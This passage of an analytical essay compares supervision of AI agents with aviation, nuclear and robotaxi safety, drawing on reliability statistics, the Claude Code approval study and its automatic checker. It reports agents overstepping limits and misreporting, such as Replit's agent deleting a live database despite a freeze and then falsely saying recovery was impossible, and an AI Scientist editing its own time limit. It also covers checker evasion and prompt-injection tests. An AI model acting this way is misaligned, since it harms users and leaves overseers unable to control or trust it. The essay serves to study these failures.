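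A developer's past successes are only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which, after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier models all met a safety target, the chance that the eleventh will is 11/12, or about 92%. This is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones.

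### Why agents are easier to test, and why that is not enough

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and whose tests run quickly. Assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculated a test time of about 1.1 million years at ten inputs a second, 16 months at one input a day, and 16 days at one a month. They set the exception aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second.

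An agent that pays invoices may act only 20 times a day, and testers can run many copies of it at once. If each trial takes a minute, 1,000 copies can finish 3 million trials in 50 hours. That may be expensive, but it is possible, and to that extent the testing limit from aviation is less severe for agents.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that easier simulation had shifted the doubt to whether the test setup and the method of judging results can be trusted. For the invoice agent, the testers have to judge 3 million payments. A second model could do this, but if it wrongly flagged one correct payment in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms. If it shared the agent's blind spots, it might miss the failures the testers were looking for.

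The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 test invoices 10,000 times each gives 3 million trials but doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of invoice. A model that detects a test might also behave well only during the test.

Testers have to start counting again whenever the vendor changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can build confidence that it did not. Replacing a model is a much larger change than fixing a bug. If 1,000 customers each gave a vendor's agent 5,000 tasks a year, it would take about seven months of normal use to reach 3 million tasks. By then the vendor might have replaced the model. It would also have to rely on customers to notice and report failures.

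Most tasks do not need failure rates as low as aviation's. If a wrong payment costs $1,000 and the bank can usually recover it, a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be good enough, and running 30,000 trials to check it is practical. DO-178C already requires more evidence for software that could do more harm. The limit matters most for failures that are both rare and severe, which are the kind expected to remain after the shift.

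### Repeating the same task

Randomness makes each test less informative. If a deterministic program handles an invoice correctly once, it will do so again as long as nothing else changes. An agent that mishandles the same invoice once in 50 runs has a 98% chance of passing a single test.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran every task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. One benchmark has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They turned off the random choice of words where possible, but the results still varied, which can happen because of hardware rounding or changes in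 server load.

To measure consistency separately from success, they calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's success rate, and averaged the scores across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

Overall reliability rose far less than accuracy, improving moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service may be more structured, which makes it easier to behave consistently. If so, this supports the case for narrow agents.

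Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. They coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed. On the general tasks, however, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which a supervisor needs to know to decide what to check.

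A very accurate agent would also score well on consistency under the formula. One that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would score 0.96. But its failures would be scattered across tasks, and five runs of a given task would seldom include one.

The results on rule-breaking are more encouraging. In customer service, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the ban on unauthorised changes to a booking. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Failures became rarer without becoming more severe on average, although a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The sample is also small, with 26 tasks run five times each for a total of 130 trials. By the rule of three, a model that broke no rules in those trials could still break one in about 2% of cases, and that estimate is too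 low because the trials repeat the same tasks.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Testers can study rare failures with fewer trials if they know what triggers them. Suppose an agent pays a fraudster only when an invoice contains a hidden instruction to do so. If 1 invoice in 10,000 contains such an instruction and the agent obeys it 1 time in 100, the agent makes one such payment per million invoices. Testers using ordinary invoices would need 3 million clean trials to rule out a higher rate. Testers using only invoices with hidden instructions would need 300 clean trials to show that the agent obeys less than 1 time in 100. They could then multiply that figure by the share of invoices that contain such instructions to get a limit on the overall rate.

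This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers make a rare condition common and correct for it afterwards. It depends on a good estimate of how often the condition occurs, and fraudsters can change that frequency. It also cannot find triggers that nobody has thought of.

Another method uses the fact that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Testers with access to these probabilities can work out how likely a forbidden output is without waiting for the model to produce it. They can do this for many different requests and look at the most dangerous one. Suppose they get these results:

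| Requests examined | Highest chance of the forbidden output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the trend continues, the most dangerous of 10 million requests will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the output, even though none of the testers' trials produced it.

The forecast assumes that the trend continues a thousand times beyond the data. Hydrologists take a similar risk when they estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of records. The method suits outputs that a tester can specify, such as the recipe for a particular poison. It is harder to apply to an agent, which could delete a company's files through thousands of sequences of commands. The trend would not hold at all for a model that behaved differently outside tests. These forecasts are therefore more useful for revealing a danger than for ruling one out.

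### Driverless cars

Among systems with learned components, driverless cars have the best-counted accident record. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

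| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo produced these figures itself, but its crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the count of all injuries but not in the other two rows, so its own record probably looks slightly worse in those rows than it should.

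Other choices may favour Waymo. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it does not account for the time of day. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even if it may have contributed to them. Quartz (2026) reports another reservation from analysts, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Keeping the cars within this operating envelope limits what the record shows about other roads, but it is also part of why the cars are safe.

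These choices cannot easily explain such a large reduction, so the record supports the claim that accidents become rarer, but not that they become more severe, because the most serious crashes fell the most. The mix of crashes also changed. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers and about 48% of Waymo's, although their number fell by nearly half, while crashes at junctions fell by 96%.

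The record is too short to show much about deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the rule of three would only bound the rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the average for all American roads is a little over one death per 100 million miles. The mileage also covers several versions of the software, so strictly it is evidence about a mixture of them. Waymo does not treat the record as proof that the cars are safe enough. It judges that with a safety case before releasing new software.

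A firm could build a similar record for an agent that pays invoices, by counting payments and errors and comparing the agent's error rate with that of the firm's clerks. For an agent that does whatever its user asks, there is no natural unit like the mile and usually no record of how well people did the same work.

Crash rates also leave out some problems that matter for a fleet, such as flaws that cars can share because they run the same software. Waymo has recalled its software several times, which means updating every affected car. One recall came after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023, a mistake two human drivers would be unlikely to share. Another, in December 2025, followed reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

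On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they see. These workers could handle occasional requests, but during the power cut so many cars asked at once that the staff could not keep up. Cars stood still in the streets and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

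## Trained operators and ordinary users as supervisors

The remote staff who fell behind during the San Francisco power cut were doing a job that Waymo had given them, whereas most people who supervise an AI agent are trying to get some other work done at the same time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that human oversight "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to appoint people to do it, train them, and give them the time and the means to step in. The law requires this in aviation and nuclear power.

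### What a licence demands

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Applicants must pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. According to *Operators' Licenses* in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, they must first have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. The licence covers only that plant, and eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* gives the conditions for keeping it. The rules for airline pilots are in eCFR's *Pilot qualification* and LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*.

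| | Reactor operator | Airline pilot | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days | None required |
| Regular tests | Operating test every year, and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years | For captains, a check in the type every year, and a check or simulator course every six months | None required |
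| After a lapse | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, one with a simulated engine failure | Open the program again |

Reactor operators also rehearse failures they may never see, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. One of these failures is a malfunction in an automatic control system, the situation Bainbridge worried about.

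Staffing rules are just as strict. NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* describes a supervisor who left the control room for about 40 seconds while the plant was shut down, realised his mistake and went back. At the Byron plant in Illinois in 1993, the only senior operator in the control room left for about 22 minutes to look at an equipment problem while one of the two reactors was at full power. The other operators noticed his absence only when a colleague called to speak to him.

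It is hard to tell how much these rules help operators catch errors. The crew of Air France 447 held valid licences, and the few simulator studies of professionals are inconclusive. But the rules guarantee that somebody who has recently done the work by hand is watching.

There is no guarantee that the people supervising AI agents have been trained to do so. Anthropic has published the most data on who these people are, drawn from Claude Code, its agent for programming and other computer work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, including managers, designers, scientists and lawyers as well as programmers. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and about 2,400 words of output.

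Knowledge of the task mattered more than being a programmer. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with nothing written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a modest amount of training might help a lot. But these figures measure whether people got what they wanted, and a user can be satisfied with a session in which the agent did something dangerous.

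### The approval study

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each command that could change something. Anthropic then switched most individual and small-team customers to "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

In the main experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

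The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic checker blocked 937 (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only six that it had allowed.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This resembles the decline in the old vigilance experiments, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the swap was random. If it was not, the people who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest.

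People and the checker both caught 137 commands, and both missed 110. Adding human review of every command to the checker would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The second figure is rough because it rests on six cases, but it suggests that the commands the checker missed tended to be harder for people to catch too.

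Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the product and auto mode makes it more attractive. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they were not working on their own code, had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and had a paid task to finish. An engineer guarding a company's customer database would probably do better. On the other hand, the planted command was obvious, and real harmful commands often look like ordinary work. These objections cannot easily account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% should not be taken as the catch rate of people in general.

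### What users do outside the laboratory

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they supervise, because most requests are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which is a more informative figure. People evidently do read when the question is about the work and comes up once instead of dozens of times. But they often reject plans as a matter of taste, and a sensible plan can still contain a dangerous step.

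Many users had already stopped supervising individual actions. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Without an automatic checker, actions would therefore often have run unchecked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only sessions from customers who allow it to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

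This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the users chose their own mode. Cautious people may have picked manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have had the same overall rate of serious harm.

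### Approving less and interrupting more

A user can also supervise by watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong, much as a pilot monitors an autopilot. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) suggests that people move towards this as they gain experience. Newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

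Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest, and concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

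The reasons for the interruptions matter more than the number. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these interruptions look like someone stopping a dangerous action. An interruption also has to come in time, and a person watching a stream of commands cannot stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

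Mistakes in supervision matter less when the work can be undone. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface as apparently irreversible. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before releasing it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so a user who is watching could have much less basis for deciding when to interrupt.

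In the same data, people were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Approving each step of a long task is impractical, so people pay less attention to complex work even though it needs more.

### What the catch rates do to expected loss

These figures give the middle term of the formula for expected loss. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agent sessions a year, one session in 1,000 includes a dangerous command, and each such command costs $50,000 if it is executed.

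| Supervisor | Catch rate | Dangerous commands that run | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| User after 50 requests | 5% | 9.5 | $475,000 |
| User, average in the study | 13.6% | 8.6 | $432,000 |
| Checker, real cases | 83% | 1.7 | $85,000 |
| Checker, in the study | 89% | 1.1 | $55,000 |
| Checker and user together | 89.6% | 1.0 | $52,000 |

The fourth row uses the August experiment. The third comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the checker. That version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at the company. With so few cases, the true miss rate could have been from about 9% to 30%. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and the agent usually had to try once more when this happened.

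Going from the average user to the checker cuts the loss nearly eightfold, but the firm could lose that gain by changing what it asks of the agent. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands rose in proportion, the loss would go from $55,000 to about $69,000, still far below the loss with the average user. The larger risk is that a firm that trusts the checker may leave agents running overnight with access to live systems. If that raised the average cost of a missed command from $50,000 to $400,000, the firm would be slightly worse off than with its inattentive staff. Accidents would then be rarer and more severe, which is the expected shift.

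### Whether supervising wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument about declining human attention, holding that "oversight degrades the overseer". In its account, users must do a job and supervise a machine at the same time. The agent produces more than they can read, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As in Bainbridge's argument, they also lose practice and so become less able to judge the next result.

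Developers often treat approval as a sign of success and may train later models on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour output that is easy to skim, which makes careful reading rarer still. This feedback loop is an inference from related findings, and nobody has yet measured it in agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise while the next ones are already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Much of their evidence comes from studies of other AI tools, such as chatbots that help write essays, or from developers' own accounts.

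The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is probably due to fatigue or habit, which a break might cure, whereas a loss of skill would still be there the next morning.

The best-measured case of lost skill with AI comes from medicine. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of several hospitals that introduced an AI aid to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Afterward, doctors working without the aid found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall.

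In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for making sure pilots kept up the skill.

Gan and Gan then ask what a better checker does to the people behind it. In their model, an organisation pays for practice only as long as the practice reduces errors enough to be worth the cost, and a good checker leaves fewer errors to reduce. They compare two organisations with invented but plausible numbers:

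| Errors detected | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the better checker stops practising altogether. On these figures, it still misses fewer errors overall than the other organisation unless its checker is out of action more than about 19% of the time, and the true threshold is higher because staff begin retraining once the checker fails. But an attacker who could disable the checker, or who waited for it to fail, would face staff who miss nearly four errors in five.

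The problem may be worse for an agent's user than for a doctor or pilot, because someone who has never paid a supplier by hand has no skill to lose and no way to learn it on the job.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that look much like a licensing regime. Staff would regularly do the task without AI, rotate between jobs and take enforced breaks. Firms would plant known errors in an agent's output, and anyone who missed one would rest or retrain. In effect, the August experiment tested 1,053 people this way once, and a firm could test its own staff every month at little cost. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to judge employees. Airlines and nuclear plants accept that burden, but it would be odd to impose it on someone using an agent to book a holiday.

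### Checkers, terrain warnings and interlocks

Terrain warnings on airliners and interlocks like those on the Therac-20 are two precedents from industrial automation for the automatic checker. Both have good records, but a warning leaves the decision to the crew, while an interlock blocks the action whatever the operator wants.

A terrain warning works because it measures the aircraft's height directly, without relying on where the crew believe they are. Anthropic's checker similarly reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a file can reach it. When an internal upload failed at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The checker blocked the command and asked the user what to do.

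Keeping the evidence separate also makes sense for AI agents, but the checker does not have the reliability of an interlock. An interlock tests a condition that engineers can state exactly, such as the position of a turntable, while the checker has to judge whether a person consented. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The checker is also a language model, so unlike a steel interlock, it may share the agent's blind spots.

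Outside tests give mixed evidence on how hard the checker is to fool. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The checker missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. In an evaluation by the firm Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions failed in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without the checker, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

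A true interlock for an agent would sit outside any model, as when a bank refuses payments to unlisted accounts. Claude Code's sandbox is one such interlock. It keeps commands from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability.

Nuclear regulators have recently set out when a machine may take over from a human supervisor. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC completed its rules for advanced reactors in March. According to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant qualifies for a lighter form of operator licensing if it can meet the safety criteria without human action. CustomsMobile's copy of the rules adds that the plant must rely on safety features that no credible human error could disable. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*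 allows either an automatic system or a licensed operator to refuse grid requests for more power than a plant can safely supply.

Claude Code's checker would not qualify, because it misses some dangerous actions and any user can switch it off unless an administrator has forced it on. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users may also be unprepared to take over from the checker. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the session is probably unusual, and the user may not have looked at a command for hours. The NRC foresaw this problem even for plants that need no human action, and it still requires their operators to train, pass examinations, watch the reactor around the clock and be able to shut it down from where they sit.

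## Automation that explains itself in fluent language

A reactor operator learns the state of the plant from instruments, whereas the user of an AI agent can ask it in plain English what it is doing. If the answers are reliable, this could remove mode confusion, a common problem in industrial automation and one of the best documented. Mode confusion occurs when people act on a wrong belief about which state or setting a machine is in.

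### Mode confusion in the cockpit

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Typing a password with caps lock on is a simple example of mode confusion. On a simple device, the user soon notices the mistake, and the mode changes only when the user changes it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the early 1990s, argued that computerised cockpits had made the problem harder. Pilots had at least five ways to make the aircraft change altitude, and several displays each showed part of the current setting. The system could also change mode on its own, for example on reaching a target altitude.

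Twenty pilots flew a simulated flight that included some unusual events. When a takeoff had to be abandoned, only four pilots responded correctly, and most of the others did not understand what the automatic throttle would do at that point. Later, the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, and its markers vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Some said afterwards that they had not known about these gaps in their knowledge.

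The standard example of mode confusion is Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* gives the usual explanation. The autopilot could control a descent by angle in degrees or by rate in feet per minute. Pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and switched between them with a button. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33". The captain had planned a descent at 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the normal rate, and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later.

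The French inquiry was more cautious than many retellings. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), investigators could not establish with certainty why the descent rate was so high. They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control panel had malfunctioned. They did not rule out a malfunction, because a panel of the same type passed a corrupted value to the autopilot some months after the crash.

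The crew did not notice the descent rate, whatever had set it, although their instruments showed the steep descent, the nose-down attitude and the rising speed. The pilots had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, had changed their approach late, and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the Commission concluded that the design of the controls seemed to make such mix-ups likely, and that the main flight display made them hard for pilots to spot.

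### Modes that exist only as words

AI agents have modes too. An agent may be planning or acting, asking before each action or proceeding without asking, and working on test data or live data. It may still be following an instruction from three hours ago, or it may have lost track of it. On the A320, a switch determined the mode and a display showed it, though poorly. Some of an agent's modes are also software settings, but others are only sentences in a conversation, which the model may not follow.

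| Mode | As a software setting | As a sentence in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or acting | A plan mode that blocks changes to code and data | "Don't change anything yet" |
| Asking or going ahead | Approval requests built into the program | "Check with me before you delete anything" |
| Test data or live data | Separate databases, with the agent connected to only one | "Only use the test data" |

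Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-language requests, has described planning both with and without a separate mode. Replit (2025) announced a plan mode in September of that year, and Replit's *Plan Mode* describes it as a way to plan without changing an app's code or data. According to another page of Replit's documentation, the agent often proposes a plan unprompted outside that mode, and users who want only a plan should say so explicitly. This is convenient, but it makes the boundary between planning and acting depend on how the agent interprets the user's request.

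A mode set only by an instruction in plain language can also lapse. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, quotes one who found agents "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers therefore kept the plan in view throughout the work. Nothing on the screen shows that an instruction has lapsed, and the pilots Sarter and Woods studied were slow to notice when something had disappeared.

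Users may also not know which of their words the system is using. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, cite a survey in which the main usability complaint about AI programming assistants was that people did not know which parts of their code or comments had shaped the output.

Some reported incidents look like mode confusion in its original sense. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In 38 of them, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. For example, Meta's AI app published people's conversations in a public feed, and many users did not fully realise it. In another incident in the collection, the misleading indication was the chatbot's own statement. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the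 nearest McDonald's.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He declared a freeze on code changes and, by SaaStr's account, gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

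Lemkin had two wrong beliefs about the state of the system. He expected the freeze to hold, but Replit could not enforce one, so the freeze was only text that the agent processed along with everything else. SaaStr had also assumed that the preview version of the app used a separate database, but it shared one with the live app. A few days later Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in such tools. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after that post.

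Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened, which no pilot could do with an autopilot. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and breaking explicit instructions, which was true. But it also said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work, and the rollback did work. SaaStr's explanation is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, yet it still answered confidently and in the same style as its true admission.

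The agent's explanation of its motive deserves the same doubt. News reports repeated that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but their evidence is the agent's own reply. The Air Inter investigators had a voice recording, radar tracks and flight data, and still declined to name a cause with certainty. Public knowledge of the Replit case comes mainly from one customer's posts and the agent's messages, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

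An agent's false report that data can't be recovered raises the expected loss by making the accident more severe. Suppose restoring a database costs $2,000 in staff time and rebuilding it costs $50,000. If half of users believe the report and rebuild, the average cost is $26,000, or 13 times the cost of restoring it. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

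### Whether asking the agent removes the confusion

The hopeful hypothesis is that an agent people can question removes mode confusion. The A320's display showed only a number, so the crew had to work out the unit. A system that used language could have told the crew that the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet a minute, four times the rate for that approach, and a pilot who was unsure could have asked why. People need no training to ask a question. An agent can also restate an instruction before acting on it, so the user can correct a misunderstanding.

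People with mode confusion do not know they are confused. The Air Inter crew had the true descent rate in front of them and did not look at it, so they would have had little reason to ask about it. A system that could explain itself in language would have helped them only if it had reported the right fact at the right moment without being asked. An agent that reports facts all day produces so many messages that the important one can go unread.

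The rival hypothesis is that an agent's fluent account of its actions hides the confusion. A pilot can misread a cockpit instrument, but its reading does not depend on the autopilot's description of itself. An agent's explanation comes from the same model that made the mistake. If the agent has lost an instruction to freeze the code, it will probably report that it followed all its instructions.

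The value of an answer therefore depends on how closely the two errors are linked. Suppose an agent breaks an instruction in 1 session out of 100, and the user always asks at the end whether it did. If the agent admits to 80% of its breaches and never reports a false one, a "no" lowers the chance of a breach from 1% to about 0.2%. If it admits to only 10%, because it usually has no trace of the instruction it broke, a "no" lowers the chance only to about 0.9%. The user has then learned almost nothing, but may feel reassured enough not to check the files.

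### How people treat fluent answers

Research on language models suggests that people give fluent answers more weight than they deserve. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's responses, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experts rely on AI too much as well, especially just outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. These are forms of automation bias, and fluent writing can encourage them in a way that an instrument such as an altimeter can't.

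Explanations can make this worse when they present a fault as normal. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, customers of the coding company Cursor complained about a login bug, and an AI support agent that signed its messages "Sam" replied that the behaviour was company policy. No such policy existed. A bare error message would have left customers suspecting a bug, but they took the reply as official, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

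Agreeable answers may also earn more trust than accurate ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite a comparison in which users trusted and preferred the models that sided with them more often than human judges did. Training on users' approval may already favour output that is easy to skim, and it could also favour reports that users are unlikely to doubt.

An agent could offset some of this by stating how sure it is, but only if its confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices, gets 10 wrong, and marks every one "90% sure". Its confidence is right on average, but the clerk can't tell which 10 to check. If the agent instead marked 20 invoices as doubtful, and 9 of the 10 errors were among them, the clerk could catch those 9 by checking only the 20. On general tasks, agents still seem closer to the first case, since the newer models that Rabanser and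 colleagues tested were no better than older ones at picking out their own wrong answers.

### Plans and written reasoning

Many developers use an agent's plan to judge its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who assumed the plan accurately showed what the agent had done. They judged the code by how good the plan seemed, which took much less effort than reading the code. They had often spent a long time drafting the plan with the agent, which may have made it feel more reliable.

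Reading an agent's plan instead of checking its actions works only if the agent does what the plan describes. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Agents revise their plans when they run into errors or missing information. Even if an agent carries out each step as written 95% of the time, it will follow a 12-step plan exactly only about 54% of the time. Many of the departures will be harmless or even improvements, but a person who reads only the plan won't see any of them.

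Passi and Singh give an example from Sakana AI, whose "AI Scientist" runs its own experiments. When experiments ran over the time limit the company had set for each one, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The final results alone might not have revealed this, and neither would a plan that listed the right experiments.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a closer view of how they reach their answers. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Reasoning that reaches the same answer through a plausible argument without mentioning the hint would mislead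 anyone who relied on it to check the model.

Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that agents do give misleading accounts of this kind, including reasoning that does not reflect what drove an action and reports that conceal failures. They also cite a study in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

This problem could grow if models come to solve hard tasks without writing out their steps, or learn to control what those steps show. But even unfaithful reasoning can expose some problems. Finding a plan to delete a database in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to stop the agent, but finding nothing is a much weaker reason to let it continue.

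Conversation with an agent probably reduces confusion about the task more than confusion about what the agent has done. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers had agents interview them about missing details, test their draft plans for weaknesses, and compare plans from several agents to see where they disagreed. Before the work begins, the user is the authority on what they want and can tell at once if the agent has misunderstood. Afterward, the agent is describing things the user has not seen, so the user has less to check its account against.

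### Design measures

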